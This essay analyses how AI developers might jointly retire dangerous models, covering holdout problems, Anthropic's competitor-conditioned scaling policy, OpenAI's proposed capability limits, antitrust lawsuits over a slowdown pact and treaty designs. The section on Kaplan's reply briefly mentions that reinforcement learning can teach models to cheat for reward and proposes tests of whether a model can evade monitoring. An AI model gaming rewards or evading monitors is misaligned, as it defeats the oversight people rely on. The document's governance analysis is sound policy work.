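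A company that was too far behind to sign the contract may have an equally dangerous model six months after the signers retire theirs. If the contract ends when that happens, any such newcomer can release everyone from it. If it doesn't, the signers lose customers to the newcomer, and they will have foreseen this before signing. Deleting the retired models helps a little, because the signers then can't put them back on sale the next day.

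One holdout may be enough to stop the contract from starting. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of signing, all five will sign only 59 percent of the time. Requiring only four signatures raises the chance that the contract starts to 92 percent, but it leaves a fifth developer that doesn't sign free to take customers from the other four.

Treaties have the same difficulty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled, and its restrictions on trade with non-members made staying out less attractive. Governments could apply similar pressure by refusing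 to buy from AI developers that won't commit. Rival developers could not safely organise such a boycott themselves, because it too could be illegal under American competition law.

Dangerous models would also keep running if developers waited for every competitor to sign before acting. The interim limits in a retirement timetable should therefore apply whatever competitors do. A developer that blocks advanced biology questions loses some customers, but far fewer than one that withdraws the model, so it has less need for competitors to do the same.

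### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's current scaling policy contains the most detailed competitor conditions that a leading developer has adopted. Anthropic wrote it after deciding it could no longer promise to meet its safety standards regardless of what others did.

| Scenario | Evidence that starts it | What Anthropic promises | When the promise ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
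| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays until it can | No stated end, but presumably when one of them falls short |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay | When Anthropic matches it |

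In the policy, "highly capable" refers only to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that helped people make biological weapons but did not cross that threshold would not count. So in the invented case, neither Anthropic's lead nor its rivals' good safety measures would oblige the company to delay anything.

The promise about leading is weakest when a rival is close behind. Amodei has described American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's lead could disappear during a ninety-day retirement schedule. The company could then stop the schedule and put the model back on sale, and the public would face two dangerous models instead of one. Anthropic can reply that a delay is most useful while nobody else has such a model, and that a careful developer shouldn't hold back indefinitely while a careless one sells. That is a fair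 reason to end a pause on new development, but not to restore a model the company has found too dangerous to run.

Anthropic would also have to know a lot about its rivals' unreleased models, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. It promises to use its best judgment. But the first promise requires *clear evidence* of a lead, so it doesn't bind Anthropic when the company is honestly unsure about a competitor. A stricter rule would assume that Anthropic has a lead until the company can show that a rival has caught up.

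The scenario about careful competitors has the holdout problem, because a single careless company with a highly capable model is enough to stop it from applying. The policy therefore leaves a large gap when several developers are roughly level and one has poor safeguards, since Anthropic is then neither ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals. This may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic has said it would then consider a pause, but it has promised only to try to copy cheap improvements. If it went ahead despite a high risk across the industry, and justified this partly by the danger of other companies' models, its Risk Report would have to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, and outsiders could at least check that comparison.

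Anthropic might not have to retire a model just because a rival retired an equally dangerous one. The rival's retirement might count as a better safeguard, but Anthropic could say that retiring its own model would cost more, and in any case it would only have to make an effort.

### Promises and proposals from elsewhere

The best-known promise of this sort is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this commitment in arguing for more cooperation between companies. The charter suggests that the promise might apply once the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, but leaves the details to be worked out case by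 case. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, and it appears never to have judged that one qualified.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April, neither repeats nor withdraws the promise. It says OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much vaguer than a promise to stand aside for a competitor, though even the original wording didn't specify whether OpenAI would stop selling its existing products.

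Coordinated pausing, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, is closer to a shared retirement trigger. As Felstead describes it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A transition commitment would have to end with a retirement date instead of a restart.

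Under the scheme, a developer could lose its product because of another developer's test result, which gives all developers a reason to test less thoroughly. A company with little revenue at stake might welcome a bad result that stopped its larger rivals. Having one independent auditor test every company's models by the same method would reduce both problems.

OpenAI returned to joint limits on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, each developer would also show that it has sufficient safeguards before going past a limit, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which weakened its competitive position. Common standards would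 keep cautious developers from falling behind in this way.

They want to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the right next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

The proposal is still an outline. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the idea eight days earlier without giving a starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

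Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the loss figures for successive Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that a limit on loss alone would not contain the risk, because later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic uses internally.

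| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan added that companies could easily manipulate the measure, and that the limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results and can teach it to cheat to get the reward. He would combine capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

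Kaplan's figures are persuasive against using loss as the only measure, though OpenAI had already proposed combining perplexity with other evaluations. A bigger shortcoming for commitments to retire or restrict models is that both companies are discussing how to approach more powerful ones. Loss and general capability scores would not show that a model already on sale helps with biological weapons, and neither company proposed a date for withdrawing a model that does.

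### Would a joint withdrawal be legal?

Two developers that agree to withdraw their models could face a lawsuit from their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", including agreements to limit what the competitors produce or sell.

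A joint pause on research looks a lot like a limit on output, and a joint withdrawal looks even more like one because customers lose a product they are using. The developers would answer that the product is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. An engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low prices led to unsafe work, and the court would not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, with triple damages if the company lost.

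A signed promise, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties make an assurance contract work, but they also make it easier to challenge because they help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead considers it safer for each developer to sign separately with a shared auditor, though one company's failed test would still take another's product off the market.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit over these statements. They sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers, arguing that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company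 slowing down by itself, Huamani reports, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

Public endorsements of a general idea seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, but a conditional promise could be stronger. If one developer announces that it will retire its model on 1 June provided its rival does the same, and the rival then retires its own, a plaintiff could describe this as an offer and an acceptance. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy after eight film distributors went along with the same demands from a cinema chain, each knowing that the others had received them. In Appendix A, Anthropic responds to rivals' safety measures in general and doesn't ask them to take anything off sale, so it is less exposed to this argument.

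Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver limited to conversations would let developers discuss a joint retirement date but might not let them agree on one. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

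Officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the big companies from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. The article also cites a 2014 government statement that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, but notes that the statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the timing of releases. Presumably it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the timing of withdrawals either.

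Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another opposed ever letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, since this could invite similar pleas for many other causes. The objection has some force, but an exemption limited to models that outside testers have found dangerous would give companies little room for abuse. A review letter would protect companies only partly, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

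The safest course is probably for the government to coordinate the developers. Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A regulator might achieve something similar by negotiating a separate settlement with each developer, all taking effect on the same day. Each company would then know that the others were bound too, as in an assurance contract, but would make its promise only to the regulator. However, the regulator would need a legal case against each developer, and it could not bind developers in other countries.

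### What AI treaties would do about existing models

States could bind developers in different countries, but the main proposals for AI treaties focus on preventing new dangerous models. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep access to "current, safe AI applications". They mention no schedule for retiring models in their summary of the agreement.

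That is reasonable if existing models are safe. But in the invented case, testers discover the danger only after release, so somebody would have to decide whether the model still belonged among the permitted applications. A halt on training would make the retirement harder for customers, because no better model would be in development, but easier for the developer, because rivals could not use the time to train something stronger. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

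*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require close oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. An international network of government AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty's condition therefore concerns risk, not competitors' behaviour. Its outline includes no timetable for withdrawing a model that is already in service.

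One objection is that auditors may not be able to tell when a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues concede that tests of AI models are immature, and quote the UK's institute as saying that the tests can't yet certify a system as safe. Another objection is that the amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less. A treaty that adopted 10^26 as its threshold, as some American rules have done, would miss most of those models.

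Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. These would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many models that people already use. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took more than 10^25 operations. A treaty that banned models above such a threshold would therefore need a rule for existing models on the day it took effect.

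Members would need the rule again each time they lowered the threshold, which several proposals predict they will do as training methods improve. One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. If they cut it from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 would immediately exceed the limit, although its developer had broken no rule. Letting all such models run indefinitely would reward companies for training as many as possible before each cut, while switching them all off at once would hurt the customers who depend on them. A schedule like the one in Article 4 of the nuclear ban treaty would avoid both problems.

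Governments could start with what is easiest to check. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not those underground, which were beyond such detection. An AI treaty could begin with dates for ending public access, since anyone with an account can check whether a model still responds. It could leave deletion until inspectors have better methods. Such a treaty would protect the public from customers who misuse the model, but not from a government that kept a copy.
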